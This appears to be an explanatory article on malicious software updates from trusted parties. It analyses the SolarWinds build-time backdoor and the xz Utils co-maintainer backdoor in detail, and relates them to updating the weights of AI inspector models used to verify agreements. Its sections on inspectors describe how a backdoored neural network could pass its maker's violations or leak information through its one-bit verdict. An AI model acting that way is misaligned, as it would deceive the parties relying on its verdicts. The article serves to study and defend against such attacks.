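# Malicious updates from trusted maintainers: software defences and how far they protect AI inspector weights

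## Update channels, maintainers and AI inspectors

Most software keeps changing after people install it. Phones, web browsers and bank servers download and install new versions from the software's developers, often automatically and overnight. The update channel is the whole path from a proposed change to the new version running on a user's machine. Maintainers are the people entitled to accept changes to a project or to issue its releases. Some work for large companies, and others are volunteers who look after widely used components in their spare time.

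Whoever controls an update channel can change what runs on other people's machines, which makes channels worth attacking. At SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, intruders inserted malicious code during the build. In xz Utils, a compression tool common on Linux systems, a co-maintainer planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered only by a condition its author knows. Two rival states or companies that used a neural network to check each other for breaches of a rule would face the same problem, because that network would also need updates.

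### One update, stage by stage

Suppose an image viewer crashes on certain pictures. A volunteer finds the faulty lines in the source code, the text that programmers write and read, and proposes a correction. Anyone can propose changes to an open project, including attackers, but a proposal has no effect until a maintainer accepts it into the repository, which stores the official source code and its history.

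Fewer people can tamper when a change is accepted: the maintainers, anyone who has obtained a maintainer's login, and whoever runs the server that hosts the repository. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a framework of security requirements for software producers, lists a real attack for each stage of the channel. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the repository pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor. An attacker broke into the PHP programming language's own code server and inserted two malicious changes.

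The next step is the build, which turns source code into the files users install. A machine usually runs it unattended from a script. Anyone who controls the machine, the script or the tools it calls can add code to the product while the source code stays clean, as happened at SolarWinds.

A maintainer or the build service then signs the finished file and uploads it to a download server. An attacker with stolen upload credentials can replace the file there, as one did at Codecov, a code-testing company, using leaked credentials. The operator of a mirror, a server that passes on copies of other people's packages, can similarly replace the copies on it. Finally, the updater on the user's machine downloads the file, checks the signature and installs it, usually with permission to change anything else on the machine.

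### What a valid signature shows

The updater's check uses two tools, the first of which is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A fixed public procedure turns any file into a string of set length (256 bits in the common SHA-256), and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. Some files must share a hash because there are more possible files than strings, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256, so people treat files with the same hash as identical.

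A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, one that the maintainer keeps private and one that the maintainer publishes. Signing software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but only someone with the private key can make a matching signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives software updates as a common use of digital signatures, in which a company publishes its public key and signs each update with its private key.

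A valid signature shows only that someone, or some machine, with access to the private key signed this exact file, and that nobody has altered the file since. It doesn't show who used the key, whether the file was built from the published source code, or whether that code is harmless. A signature also doesn't expire by itself, so a three-year-old version with a known security hole still has a valid one. An attacker who controls a download server can use that version to replace a newer one unless the updater refuses to install a lower version number.

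### Stolen keys, compromised builds and hostile maintainers

A hostile update with a valid signature can come about in three ways, and they call for different defences.

A thief may have taken a maintainer's account or signing key. In this case the maintainer is honest and will probably notice, sooner or later, a release that nobody on the project made. The maintainer can then revoke the key and warn users. Requiring a second person to approve each change, or two keys to sign each release, makes the attack harder because the thief has to steal from two people.

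A compromised build machine can tamper with a program even when everyone involved is honest and no signing key has been stolen. The maintainers sign the program in good faith, and reviewers find nothing wrong because the source code is clean. More signatures on the same file do not help if all the signers received it from the same machine. The tampering can be detected only if someone builds the program again elsewhere and compares the results.

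The hardest case is a maintainer who is the attacker. The account and key are genuine, and a clean build machine will turn malicious source code into a malicious product. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* has no control against a producer who sets out to harm users. It advises looking for other grounds for trust, such as a large and active body of users who might spot bad code, or an organisation with a legal or reputational stake in behaving well, and calls the choice "a judgement call with no straightforward answer". The framework also doesn't address collusion between two trusted people. In principle, it does cover one person who proposes a change from one account and approves it from another, because the producer must make sure that nobody controls more than one account with review rights. A company that has met its staff can do this, but it is much less clear how a volunteer project could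 when its members know each other only online.

SLSA defines the integrity of source code partly as a match with the producer's intent, and most checks along the update channel are meant, in one way or another, to detect departures from that intent. A hostile maintainer's update gets through because it matches that intent.

### Why users cannot simply refuse

Users who stop installing updates remain exposed, because the old version has flaws too, and attackers can learn from each published fix where one of them was. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows file sharing in March 2017, and in May the WannaCry worm used that flaw to spread through machines whose owners had not installed the fix. Inspecting every update first is not realistic either, since many organisations use thousands of packages, according to SLSA.

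Waiting a week or two before installing an update is a sensible compromise against a stolen key, because the real maintainer or an early user may raise the alarm in that time. The delay does little against code that stays dormant until its author activates it, and it relies partly on other people installing the update first.

### Weights, training and a warhead verifier

Update channels can carry neural network weights as well as code. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights, a long list of numbers used in the multiplications and additions that turn an input into an output. Programmers write the short code for this arithmetic, but training sets the weights.

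A warhead verifier proposed by researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy is a small-scale example of the process. The network described in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to tell a genuine nuclear warhead from a fake without revealing the design to foreign inspectors. A neutron source makes the uranium in the object emit neutrons. A plastic wall with 400 holes, 60 per cent of them plugged in a random pattern, scrambles the picture, and a grid of 1,024 detectors behind the wall counts what arrives. The network takes these counts as input and should output 1 for a real warhead and 0 for a fake.

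The researchers simulated many such objects on a computer. Some were realistic warheads. In one fake, uranium-235 made up 49 per cent of the core's uranium, against about 96 per cent in the real thing; another lacked 4 of the core's 12 kilograms. Training starts from random weights. For each simulated reading the network produces an answer, the training program measures the error $E$ between that answer and the correct one, and it then shifts every weight $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the error:

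$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The program repeats this over the whole library of examples until results on a separate set of examples stop improving. The finished network contains no line of code that tests for enrichment or mass. Whatever test it performs is spread across the weights, and a reviewer who opens the file sees only numbers.

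This is weak evidence that such a machine works, because everything was done in simulation and Lyu and colleagues report no error rate. The claim of "extremely high accuracy" comes from a newspaper article, The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), which also lists two remaining hurdles: convincing Chinese military leaders that the system leaks nothing, and persuading other countries, especially the United States, to use it.

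The plan for winning trust is the more useful part of the paper. Earlier verifiers, known as information barriers, took secret measurements and displayed only a yes or a no. Lyu and colleagues object that these are complicated electronic systems, and that each side has to trust the other not to have hidden a back door in them. In their own scheme, the two sides run the simulations together, train the network together and seal the finished program before the inspection. This mostly moves the risk, since a back door could now sit in the training examples or the weights. Joint training is a reasonable safeguard against that, at least the first time. If a later decoy fooled the network, the two sides would have to break the seal, retrain the network and seal the program again, and the paper gives no procedure for that.

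### Why rivals might accept a verdict from a machine

The warhead verifier is an early example of an inspector model, a neural network that examines confidential material and releases only an agreed verdict, such as whether a rule was broken. Much of the recent interest in inspector models comes from people thinking about agreements on AI itself. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can tell if the others comply.

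Human inspectors are the obvious way to find out, but they could also learn about a data centre's hardware and its vulnerabilities, a risk that *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) traces the rejection of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention to similar concerns about proprietary information. Human inspection also takes a great deal of labour and cannot run continuously, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

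An automated inspector could examine everything while disclosing very little of it. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier that one country develops and the other must run on the traffic of its AI systems, with only "permitted" or "not permitted" sent back. They also suggest an "evaluations bot" that both countries build together and send in to test each other's models. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a domestic version, in which a regulator wants to know whether a firm stores user data insecurely and the firm does not want its code to leave the building. The two agree on a model, the exact question to ask it and a filter that releases only a YES or a NO.

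An AI inspector appeals to the inspected party because it limits how much information can leak. If it gives one yes-or-no answer a week and has no other way to signal, it can release at most 52 bits a year, roughly six characters of text. The inspecting party benefits because the machine can examine material that no foreign inspector would be allowed near.

The parties still need to check that they have the right machine. One existing tool for this is attestation, signed evidence from a protected chip about which program and data it is running. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a working prototype in which a language model answers questions about private documents inside such a chip. The chip computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it together with a fresh random number from the party doing the checking, so that nobody can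 pass off an old report as a new one. The parties must still trust the chip's manufacturer. Like the signature on a software update, the evidence identifies the program but does not show that the program is good. Running the model inside the chip did not by itself keep private inputs secret, because the model could repeat them in its answers, so Duddu and He had to train it further and add an output filter.

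A network with a backdoor could pass its maker's own violations. It could also leak information through the one bit it is permitted to output, for instance by reporting a false violation whenever the inspected party uses a technique that the network's maker wants to know about. Ordinary errors are less worrying. Scher and Thiergart argue that a classifier can miss most forbidden requests and still detect a serious violation, since such a violation takes many requests and catching one is enough. If the classifier missed 90 per cent of them, independently each time, the chance of missing fifty in a row would be $0.9^{50}$, about half a per cent. With a backdoor the misses are not independent, so this calculation does not apply.

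### Why the inspector has to change

Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model for known vulnerabilities and backdoors before deployment. If two rivals managed to do this and both accepted the result, they could then try to freeze the weights permanently.

An inspector network that is never updated would not stay effective. The inspected side can study what gets through, and if it has a copy of the network it can prepare evasions offline. Shumailov and colleagues therefore warn that an openly available model may be the wrong choice, though keeping the weights secret makes them harder for the other side to check. If an agreement bans a certain kind of training run, a violator might learn to split the run into pieces that each look innocent, and the network will need examples of split runs before it can recognise them. Some errors will come to light only in use, including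 false accusations, which an inspected party has good reason to want corrected. The network will also have to keep up with changes in the rules, since Scher and Thiergart expect the terms of international AI agreements to need revision, unlike a ban on making biological weapons.

So the inspector needs an update channel and a maintainer who gathers new examples and runs the training. That maintainer works for one of the rivals, or for a body that one of them suspects. The parties have to vet each new version again, and every value in the weights file may have changed since the last one. Can they accept new weights without trusting whoever made them?

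## SolarWinds: code inserted during the build

SolarWinds' main product, Orion, runs on a server inside the customer's network and monitors the other machines there. On 13 December 2020 the company acknowledged that hackers had put malicious code into Orion updates. In a regulatory filing the next day, it reported about 33,000 Orion customers (summarised in Krebs on Security, 2020). Much of the US federal government used the product.

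The intruders swapped one file on SolarWinds' build machine, and only while a build was running. The source code in the company's repository was unchanged, and the signature on those updates was genuine.

### A break-in and a rehearsal

SolarWinds' first public timeline, in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021), began in September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) dated the break-in to 4 September. By May 2021 investigators had found older traces, and SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* put the intruders inside its systems at least nine months before October 2019, which means January 2019 or earlier.

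How the attackers got in is still unknown. SolarWinds named three likely routes: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and tricking an employee into giving up a login. Its lawyers, Merrigan and Phillips (2021), told the Senate intelligence committee that investigators could not tell which route the attackers used, or rule out an earlier entry, because too little data survived from that time.

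The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, later gave a more specific account when it sued SolarWinds for misleading investors. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), the intruders logged in to the company's remote-access service in January 2019 with stolen credentials, from a device that the company did not manage. A network engineer had warned in 2018 that someone using this gap could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The two accounts are compatible, since someone still had to steal the credentials, and the SEC said an earlier entry by another route was possible. No court has tried these allegations. A July 2024 ruling dismissed most of the case (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024), and the SEC announced the end of the rest in *SolarWinds Corp. and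 Timothy G. Brown* (2025).

Once inside, the intruders studied the company for months. SolarWinds found that they had read staff email and moved files that probably contained source code, although it could not recover the contents. They then made harmless changes to the October 2019 release of Orion, apparently only to test whether they could insert code into a build. (The SEC dated the test to November.) The altered version went out to customers and nobody noticed, so the intruders knew that a change made on the build machine would pass through the rest of the update channel unchallenged.

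### How SUNSPOT swapped the file

SUNSPOT is the name SolarWinds' investigators gave to the program that did the swapping, which they found on a build server. The main public analysis is *SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the investigation. A timestamp inside the program suggests that it was built on 20 February 2020, the day SolarWinds says the attackers began inserting the real backdoor. Its file name resembled that of a Windows component, and it started whenever the machine did.

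A build of Orion began when the server launched MSBuild, a Microsoft tool that collects the source files from a folder and has them compiled into a form the computer can run. SUNSPOT's method was built around this tool.

1. Every second it went through the list of running programs, looking for MSBuild.
2. When it found one, it read from memory the command that had launched it. The command named the project under construction, and SUNSPOT left every project except Orion alone.
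3. It computed the hash of one Orion source file, InventoryManager.cs, and compared it with a hash that its authors had stored in advance. It also checked the hash of the replacement file it carried.
4. If both matched, it saved a copy of the original and put the replacement in its place under the same name. The replacement was a version of the same file with the backdoor added.
5. MSBuild compiled the altered file along with all the others. SUNSPOT waited for it to finish, restored the original and deleted the saved copy.

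The third step, the hash check, reduced the risk that a failed build would expose the intruders. They had prepared their replacement for InventoryManager.cs from a particular version of the file. If a SolarWinds programmer later edited that file, the replacement might no longer fit the rest of the program, and the build would fail. Developers investigating the failure would start on the machine where SUNSPOT was running. The hash check made SUNSPOT skip the build if the file had changed, which also kept the backdoor out until the intruders supplied a new replacement.

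The operators also enclosed the added code in instructions that switched off compiler warnings, so that no unfamiliar line would appear in the build log. They gave SUNSPOT its own stop signal as well. CrowdStrike thinks they wanted a way to end the program without killing it halfway through a swap, which could have left a half-altered source file behind and broken the build.

### From signed update to chosen victim

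The backdoor, which researchers call SUNBURST, was in SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll, an ordinary component of Orion. SolarWinds signed one backdoored copy of the file on 24 March 2020, according to *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the report in which the security company FireEye first made the attack public. Three versions of Orion, released between March and June, carried the backdoor. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, and later releases were clean.

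SUNBURST did nothing on a customer's server until its file was 12 to 14 days old. It then checked that the server belonged to an organisation's network and that certain security tools were not running. Its first outside contact was an internet address lookup that encoded the name of the customer's network. The intruders controlled the answers to these lookups, so they could see who had installed the update and choose how to respond to each. Some answers made SUNBURST shut itself down permanently. Others directed it to a server that sent it commands, such as running a file or disabling a security service. It disguised its traffic with that server as a routine Orion service.

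This selection explains why the published victim numbers differ so much. SolarWinds' filing of December 2020 said that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, later said in WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that 18,000 was the company's best estimate of how many customers had downloaded one. Some of those customers never installed the file. Others installed it on servers with no internet connection, which Orion does not need, so SUNBURST could not contact the intruders. Based on a sample of address-lookup records, SolarWinds believes that only a very small proportion of the online servers had any contact with the intruders' server. It estimates that fewer than 100 customers were hacked through SUNBURST.

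SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low figure, and it extrapolated from a sample. But other estimates are close. Insurance Journal (2023) gives nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and the SEC gives about 100 organisations in all. Roughly one recipient in 180 was chosen for further intrusion. The count for the whole spying campaign is separate, because the same group also got in by other means. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes victims who did not use Orion and cases in which the intruders guessed passwords.

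Most of the 18,000 customers escaped because the intruders did not want them. Cutting the Orion server off from the internet is the only precaution in these accounts that clearly worked, and it worked even if the customer suspected nothing.

### Two customers who noticed

In May 2020 a US government agency, which Wired identified as the Justice Department according to Insurance Journal, was trying out Orion before deciding whether to buy it. The agency saw the software contacting a website for no known reason and told SolarWinds in June. SolarWinds traced the contact to Orion's BusinessLayer, the component that held SUNBURST, and found that it was trying to send out information about the agency's network. SolarWinds investigated with the agency and two outside security firms but never found the cause.

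According to the Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, the Justice Department's team had named a specific file, but SolarWinds' engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code. They probably searched the source code in the repository, which did not contain the inserted code.

In October a customer, a cybersecurity company, reported a similar incident in which the BusinessLayer had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. The SEC quoted internal messages in which several SolarWinds employees noted the similarity to the earlier case. On a call in November the customer asked whether SolarWinds had seen such behaviour before. The SEC alleged that an employee said no and, during the call, messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds blamed a missing patch, but the customer wrote back that it looked like an unknown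 vulnerability.

The SEC also described how staff failed to escalate the warnings. SolarWinds scored incidents from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 meant telling the chief executive. An incident that affected several customers was supposed to score at least 2, but staff treated each of the two incidents as a problem at a single customer and scored both 0. SolarWinds itself said only that, with hindsight, two support cases may have been related to SUNBURST.

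FireEye found the backdoor after becoming a victim itself. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* recounts that FireEye notified SolarWinds on 12 December 2020. FireEye published its analysis the next day, and SolarWinds issued clean versions on 14 and 15 December, more than eight months after the backdoored code was signed on 24 March.

SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* notes that the United States and other governments have officially linked the hackers to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. A note added to FireEye's report in May 2022 attributes the activity to APT29, a hacking group that analysts already tracked. CrowdStrike's analysis of SUNSPOT did not attribute the attack to anyone, and SolarWinds said in January 2021 that its investigators had not independently verified the intruders'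 identity.

### Why every check passed

Source review, the first check in the channel, could not catch the backdoor because the attackers never submitted it as a proposed change. Automated scanning of the repository would have missed it for the same reason. Even an engineer who compared the source files on the build server with the repository before and after a build would have found them identical, because SUNSPOT restored the original source.

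The build finished without errors or unusual warnings, and the resulting product worked. Ordinary testing of a new version would probably miss a component that stays idle for its first 12 days.

SolarWinds signed the compiled file with its own certificate. The signature was genuine, but the attackers had tampered with the code before the file was compiled. Ramakrishna (2021) conceded in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*, submitted to the Senate, that code-signing practices "have proven to be inadequate".

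Customers who checked the update would have found nothing wrong. It came from the official website and had a valid signature. Any hash SolarWinds published would also have matched, because the company would have computed it from the same file. Waiting two weeks before installing would not have helped, because nobody found the backdoor until December.

Government certification would probably not have helped either. The evaluations that some federal buyers rely on can take up to a year, and SolarWinds had not submitted the three affected versions for them. Merrigan and Phillips told the senators that one of these evaluations, the Common Criteria certification, would not have exposed the backdoor, because its testing was too shallow. They could not say whether the Defense Department's own tests would have exposed it, since SolarWinds does not know what those tests involve.

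### The mismatch nobody looked for

The file that SolarWinds shipped did not match the source code in its repository. It contained an extra section and a few added lines that started it running. Reading these additions did not take exceptional skill, because analysts can decompile this kind of file, turning it back into something close to the original source. When CrowdStrike compared the decompiled backdoor with the source code that SUNSPOT had inserted, the two were nearly the same. Anyone with both the shipped file and the repository could have found the discrepancy. Customers had only the file, because Orion's source code is private. SolarWinds had both, but it had no routine for comparing them.

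Ramakrishna told the Senate that SolarWinds was adding checks that its compiled releases match its source code. By May 2021 the company was building its software in three separate environments, with separate logins, and comparing the results. This is a version of the independent rebuilding that a later section examines. An intruder would have to make the same swap in all three environments undetected, which is much harder than doing it once. But SolarWinds runs all three itself, so its customers still have to trust the company that the results agreed.

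The SolarWinds intruders had to insert their code on the build machine because they had no legitimate way to get it past the company's programmers. A hostile maintainer can add malicious code to the source through the normal process, and all three builds would then match.

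## xz Utils: a backdoor from a co-maintainer

Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz Utils for more than two years, became its second maintainer, and then used that position to release two backdoored versions signed with Tan's own key.

Lasse Collin and a few others designed the xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and it makes files about 30 per cent smaller than the older gzip does. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora are complete operating systems built from thousands of separate packages. Many of those packages came to depend on xz Utils. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 in Debian and Ubuntu. By 2021 Collin was running the project alone and without pay.

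The programmer Andres Freund made the attack public on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024 (Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Within days Russ Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, reconstructed Tan's dealings with the project almost day by day.

### How Jia Tan became a co-maintainer

Tan's first message to the project's mailing list, on 29 October 2021, offered a small settings file for text editors. A month later Tan sent a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which give the same output whenever anyone repeats them. Both changes were harmless, and so were the next ones. Collin accepted Tan's first piece of code on 7 February 2022.

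On 22 April someone called Jigar Kumar complained that a patch Tan had sent three days earlier had still not been merged. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote, though Collin had already accepted four of Tan's. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role.

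The messages then became harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 22 June Kumar publicly asked Tan why he could not add the changes directly. A week later Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

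Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the addresses in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox concluded that someone had created them to push Collin into giving Tan more control. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 events on GitHub, which later hosted the project. It counted eight newcomers to the list in this period, six of whom were never active at any other time. The study found no direct link between these accounts and Tan, however, and Collin had little reason to suspect one, because users of free software often complain about slow maintainers, as LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* points out.

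Tan was adding changes directly to the repository by 30 December 2022. Collin built his last release, version 5.4.1, on 11 January 2023, and Tan prepared the next one on 18 March. Przymus and Durieux put Tan's first release in December 2022, which conflicts with Cox's timeline. On 20 March 2023, Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs malformed input to find faults. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, where Tan could edit it.

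Most of the lines Tan changed over these years were in documentation and translations. Such work keeps a contributor visible and is seldom reviewed closely. Tan also announced releases, answered users' questions and reviewed other people's code, and did so competently by Przymus and Durieux's account.

### The hidden payload and its trigger

The backdoor had two parts, and Tan put them in different places.

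The larger part went into the public repository on 23 February 2024, inside two test files. A compression program needs sample files, some valid and some deliberately damaged, to check that it unpacks the valid ones and rejects the others. Since long before Tan arrived, the folder's README had explained that many of these files had no source code because they had been made by hand, byte by byte, so nobody expected to be able to read them. Tan's two files held a script and a compiled program, both scrambled. Freund thought that no test used the files, but Collin explains in review notes on Tukaani, the project's own site, that the test script tries to decompress every file in the folder, so they would have looked like ordinary samples.

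The smaller part, the trigger, was never in the repository. Tan published it on 24 February in the release archive for version 5.6.0. Many distributions build from release archives, which are the packaged source code that a project publishes for each version. For projects like xz, the archive normally contains files that the repository lacks, including a script called configure, which adapts the build to a particular machine, and its support files. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* shows that Tan added one unexpected support file, build-to-host.m4, a doctored copy of a file from Gnulib, a widely used collection of such files. Collin Funk (2024), in a reply to Freund's message, compared it with the original and found the malicious lines at once.

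When a distribution built the package, the doctored file extracted the hidden script from one test file. That script extracted the compiled backdoor from the other and had the build link it into liblzma, the xz library that other programs load. It did this only on 64-bit Linux for Intel-type processors, with the usual compiler and linker, and only if the build was producing a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats that distributions use. Freund suspected that the packaging condition was meant to frustrate investigators, since anyone who downloaded the archive and built it by hand would get a clean library.

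### From a compression library to remote logins

The backdoor targeted sshd, the OpenSSH program that lets administrators log in to a machine over the network. OpenSSH itself does not use xz. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, when it is ready to accept logins. The modified version loads a systemd library, which loaded xz's liblzma library. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not modify sshd, so it did not load liblzma this way on those systems.

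Once liblzma was in the same process as sshd, its code could interfere with the login check if it ran early enough. At startup, a program fills in a table of the addresses of the functions it will call, then locks the table. In June 2023, a "Hans Jansen" proposed a change that let liblzma choose the fastest version of a checksum function at startup, and the backdoor used this to run before the table was locked. Collin accepted this plausible improvement and reworked part of it himself. Jansen did nothing else in public until March 2024, when someone using the name urged Debian to adopt the backdoored release.

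While the table was still open, the backdoor replaced the function that sshd uses to check a certain kind of digital signature. The replacement looked for a command hidden in the certificate that a visitor presents when logging in. If the visitor held one particular private key, it ran the command with full control of the machine. Otherwise the login proceeded normally. A security tester could have probed an infected server at length and seen nothing odd except a slight delay.

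### Slow logins

Version 5.6.0 caused problems from the first day. Gentoo users reported crashes, which came from an unintentional bug in the new startup feature. On 4 March Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions, and these came from the backdoor. On 8 March Tan published a supposed fix that was unrelated to the cause. The next day Tan replaced the two test files, saying that the originals contained random data and that a fixed seed would make the new ones reproducible. The replacements contained a corrected backdoor, and version 5.6.1 followed within hours.

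Freund, who works at Microsoft on the PostgreSQL database, was using Debian's development version. Over some weeks he had noticed Valgrind errors and SSH logins that used a lot of processor time. He timed a login attempt that was bound to fail, and it took 0.299 seconds with the old liblzma and 0.807 seconds with the new one. The backdoor was using the extra half-second to search lists of function names in memory. Freund recorded which code the processor was running and followed it into liblzma. At first he assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but then he found the same doctored file in the project's own archives. He told Debian and a private list of distributors on 28 March and went public the next day.

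LWN credits both luck and a capable community for the discovery, which seems right. Freund happened to look into a half-second delay, and wrote that he was not a security researcher. He could still trace the problem to its origin because the repository, the archive and the build instructions were all public. By contrast, the Justice Department team that noticed strange traffic from Orion in 2020 had to ask SolarWinds to investigate.

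### How far the two versions spread

Freund's private warning came 33 days after 5.6.0 was released. Debian had put that version into its unstable branch on 26 February and into testing, the branch that becomes the next stable release, on 5 March. Fedora had included it in its development branch and the Fedora 40 beta. It had also reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, which delivers new versions continuously and has no separate stable release. Freund noted that most of the distributions that included it did so only in pre-release versions.

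Tan was pressing for wider adoption and began emailing a Fedora packager on 27 February. On 25 March Jansen asked Debian to move to 5.6.1. Several new addresses with no other history supported the request, and Debian made the change two days later. Tan asked Ubuntu to follow on 28 March, the day Freund raised the alarm. Based on the dates, Przymus and Durieux believe that Tan was aiming at Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, which came out on 30 April.

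The attacker may also have been short of time. On 29 February a developer proposed that the systemd library stop loading liblzma, which would have cut the backdoor's path to sshd, and the change was merged on 5 March. The developer had mentioned the plan in late January, so the researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that Tan knew of it and hurried. Solar Designer (2024) reported in a later message to the same mailing list that, after the backdoor was discovered, OpenSSH's developers removed the same path by writing systemd notification code that needs no outside library.

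Debian withdrew the bad version on the day of the private warning. It reissued the old code as 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1, a version number that updaters would treat as newer. It then stopped its build machines and rebuilt them, in case the backdoor had affected them too. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

Some copies of the backdoor were still online more than a year later. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) lists 12 Debian images that still contained it on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made system snapshots that developers build on. Images that other people had built from those 12 brought the total above 35. Binarly sells scanning software and so has an interest in such findings, but it published the hash of every image, so anyone can check them. The true number is probably higher, because the company examined only a small part of Docker Hub and only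 images derived from Debian. Debian's maintainers left the images up, arguing that users should choose current ones. The danger is limited, because an attacker would need the private key and an SSH service running inside the container, and few containers run one.

### Nobody knows who Jia Tan was

The name Tan may stand for one person or several. Freund thought it unlikely that somebody had taken over an honest maintainer's computer, because Tan had discussed the false fixes with other developers over several weeks.

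Some investigators looked for clues in the time zones of Tan's recorded changes. A few changes were recorded in zones two or three hours ahead of UTC, and the developer Alejandro Colomar suspected that these marked visits to an intelligence agency. Joey Hess (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, replied that Collin had entered many of these changes into the repository himself, which can alter the recorded time. Colomar then found a mistake in his analysis. Jacob Bachmeyer (2024), in the same discussion, quotes him as saying that some of the times seemed to come from Tan reworking Collin's changes. Collin gives similar everyday explanations in his review notes.

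LWN considers state backing a reasonable guess, given the patience and money involved, but still speculation. Collin's statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, only attributes the two bad archives to Tan. As of August 2026, Collin had not published his planned article on how the backdoor got in.

### Why the checks passed

The archives carried a valid signature made with Tan's own key, so there was no stolen key to revoke and no honest maintainer to be surprised by an unexpected release. SolarWinds had signed a file without knowing it was malicious, whereas Tan knew what was in the archives.

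A check on whether Tan had the authority to publish would have correctly confirmed it, and other organisations relied on that authority. In July 2023 Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off the new startup feature during its tests, citing a technical incompatibility. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), a program labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a listed contact for the project, and it was quickly approved. The incompatibility may well have been real. On 20 March 2024 Collin proposed Tan to the Linux kernel's developers as joint maintainer of the kernel's xz code.

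The individual changes looked normal, and nearly all of them were. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious ones, all from 2024. Collin had to review every change Tan had made since 2022, and most of the entries in his notes are just "OK". He also clears several changes that outsiders had found suspicious. LWN, for example, lists Tan's rewriting of the project's security policy as an attempt to limit disclosure, but Collin writes that he had asked Tan to simplify the project's forms for reporting problems and thought it reasonable to simplify the policy as well. Lins and colleagues count Tan's instruction to the repository to ignore build-to-host.m4 as a step in the attack, but Collin considers the setting correct because developers' tools routinely generate that file. If people who know about the backdoor can still mistake harmless changes for malicious ones and malicious changes for harmless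 ones, a reviewer in 2023 had little chance of telling them apart.

Distributions had no reason to be alarmed by an archive that differed from the repository. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on. Only 10 used an archive generated automatically from the repository. The researchers could not establish where the code came from for another 9, and the rest used archives that developers had uploaded separately or distributed some other way.

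Collin had once checked Tan's archives for an earlier, harmless release, 5.4.5. They recorded the wrong file owners, which suggested that Tan had used the wrong command to make them. Tan would not admit the mistake, and Collin kept asking. Collin then built the archive himself, compared it with Tan's, found no other difference that mattered, and let the release go ahead. The same comparison on 5.6.0 should have revealed the doctored file. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) says that Collin was taking a break from the internet when the backdoor went in. That cannot be the whole explanation, because, according to his notes, he discussed changes with Tan in the rush before 5.6.0 and again on the day of 5.6.1.

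### What would have exposed it

The most direct remedy that Lins and colleagues propose is to stop trusting archives that one person makes on a private computer. An automatic service could generate the archives from instructions kept in the repository, or distributions could build from the repository itself. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day of Freund's private warning. Either method would have stopped this attack, because the test files do nothing without the trigger. Rebuilding the package from the published archive would not have helped, since every rebuild would have produced the same backdoored library.

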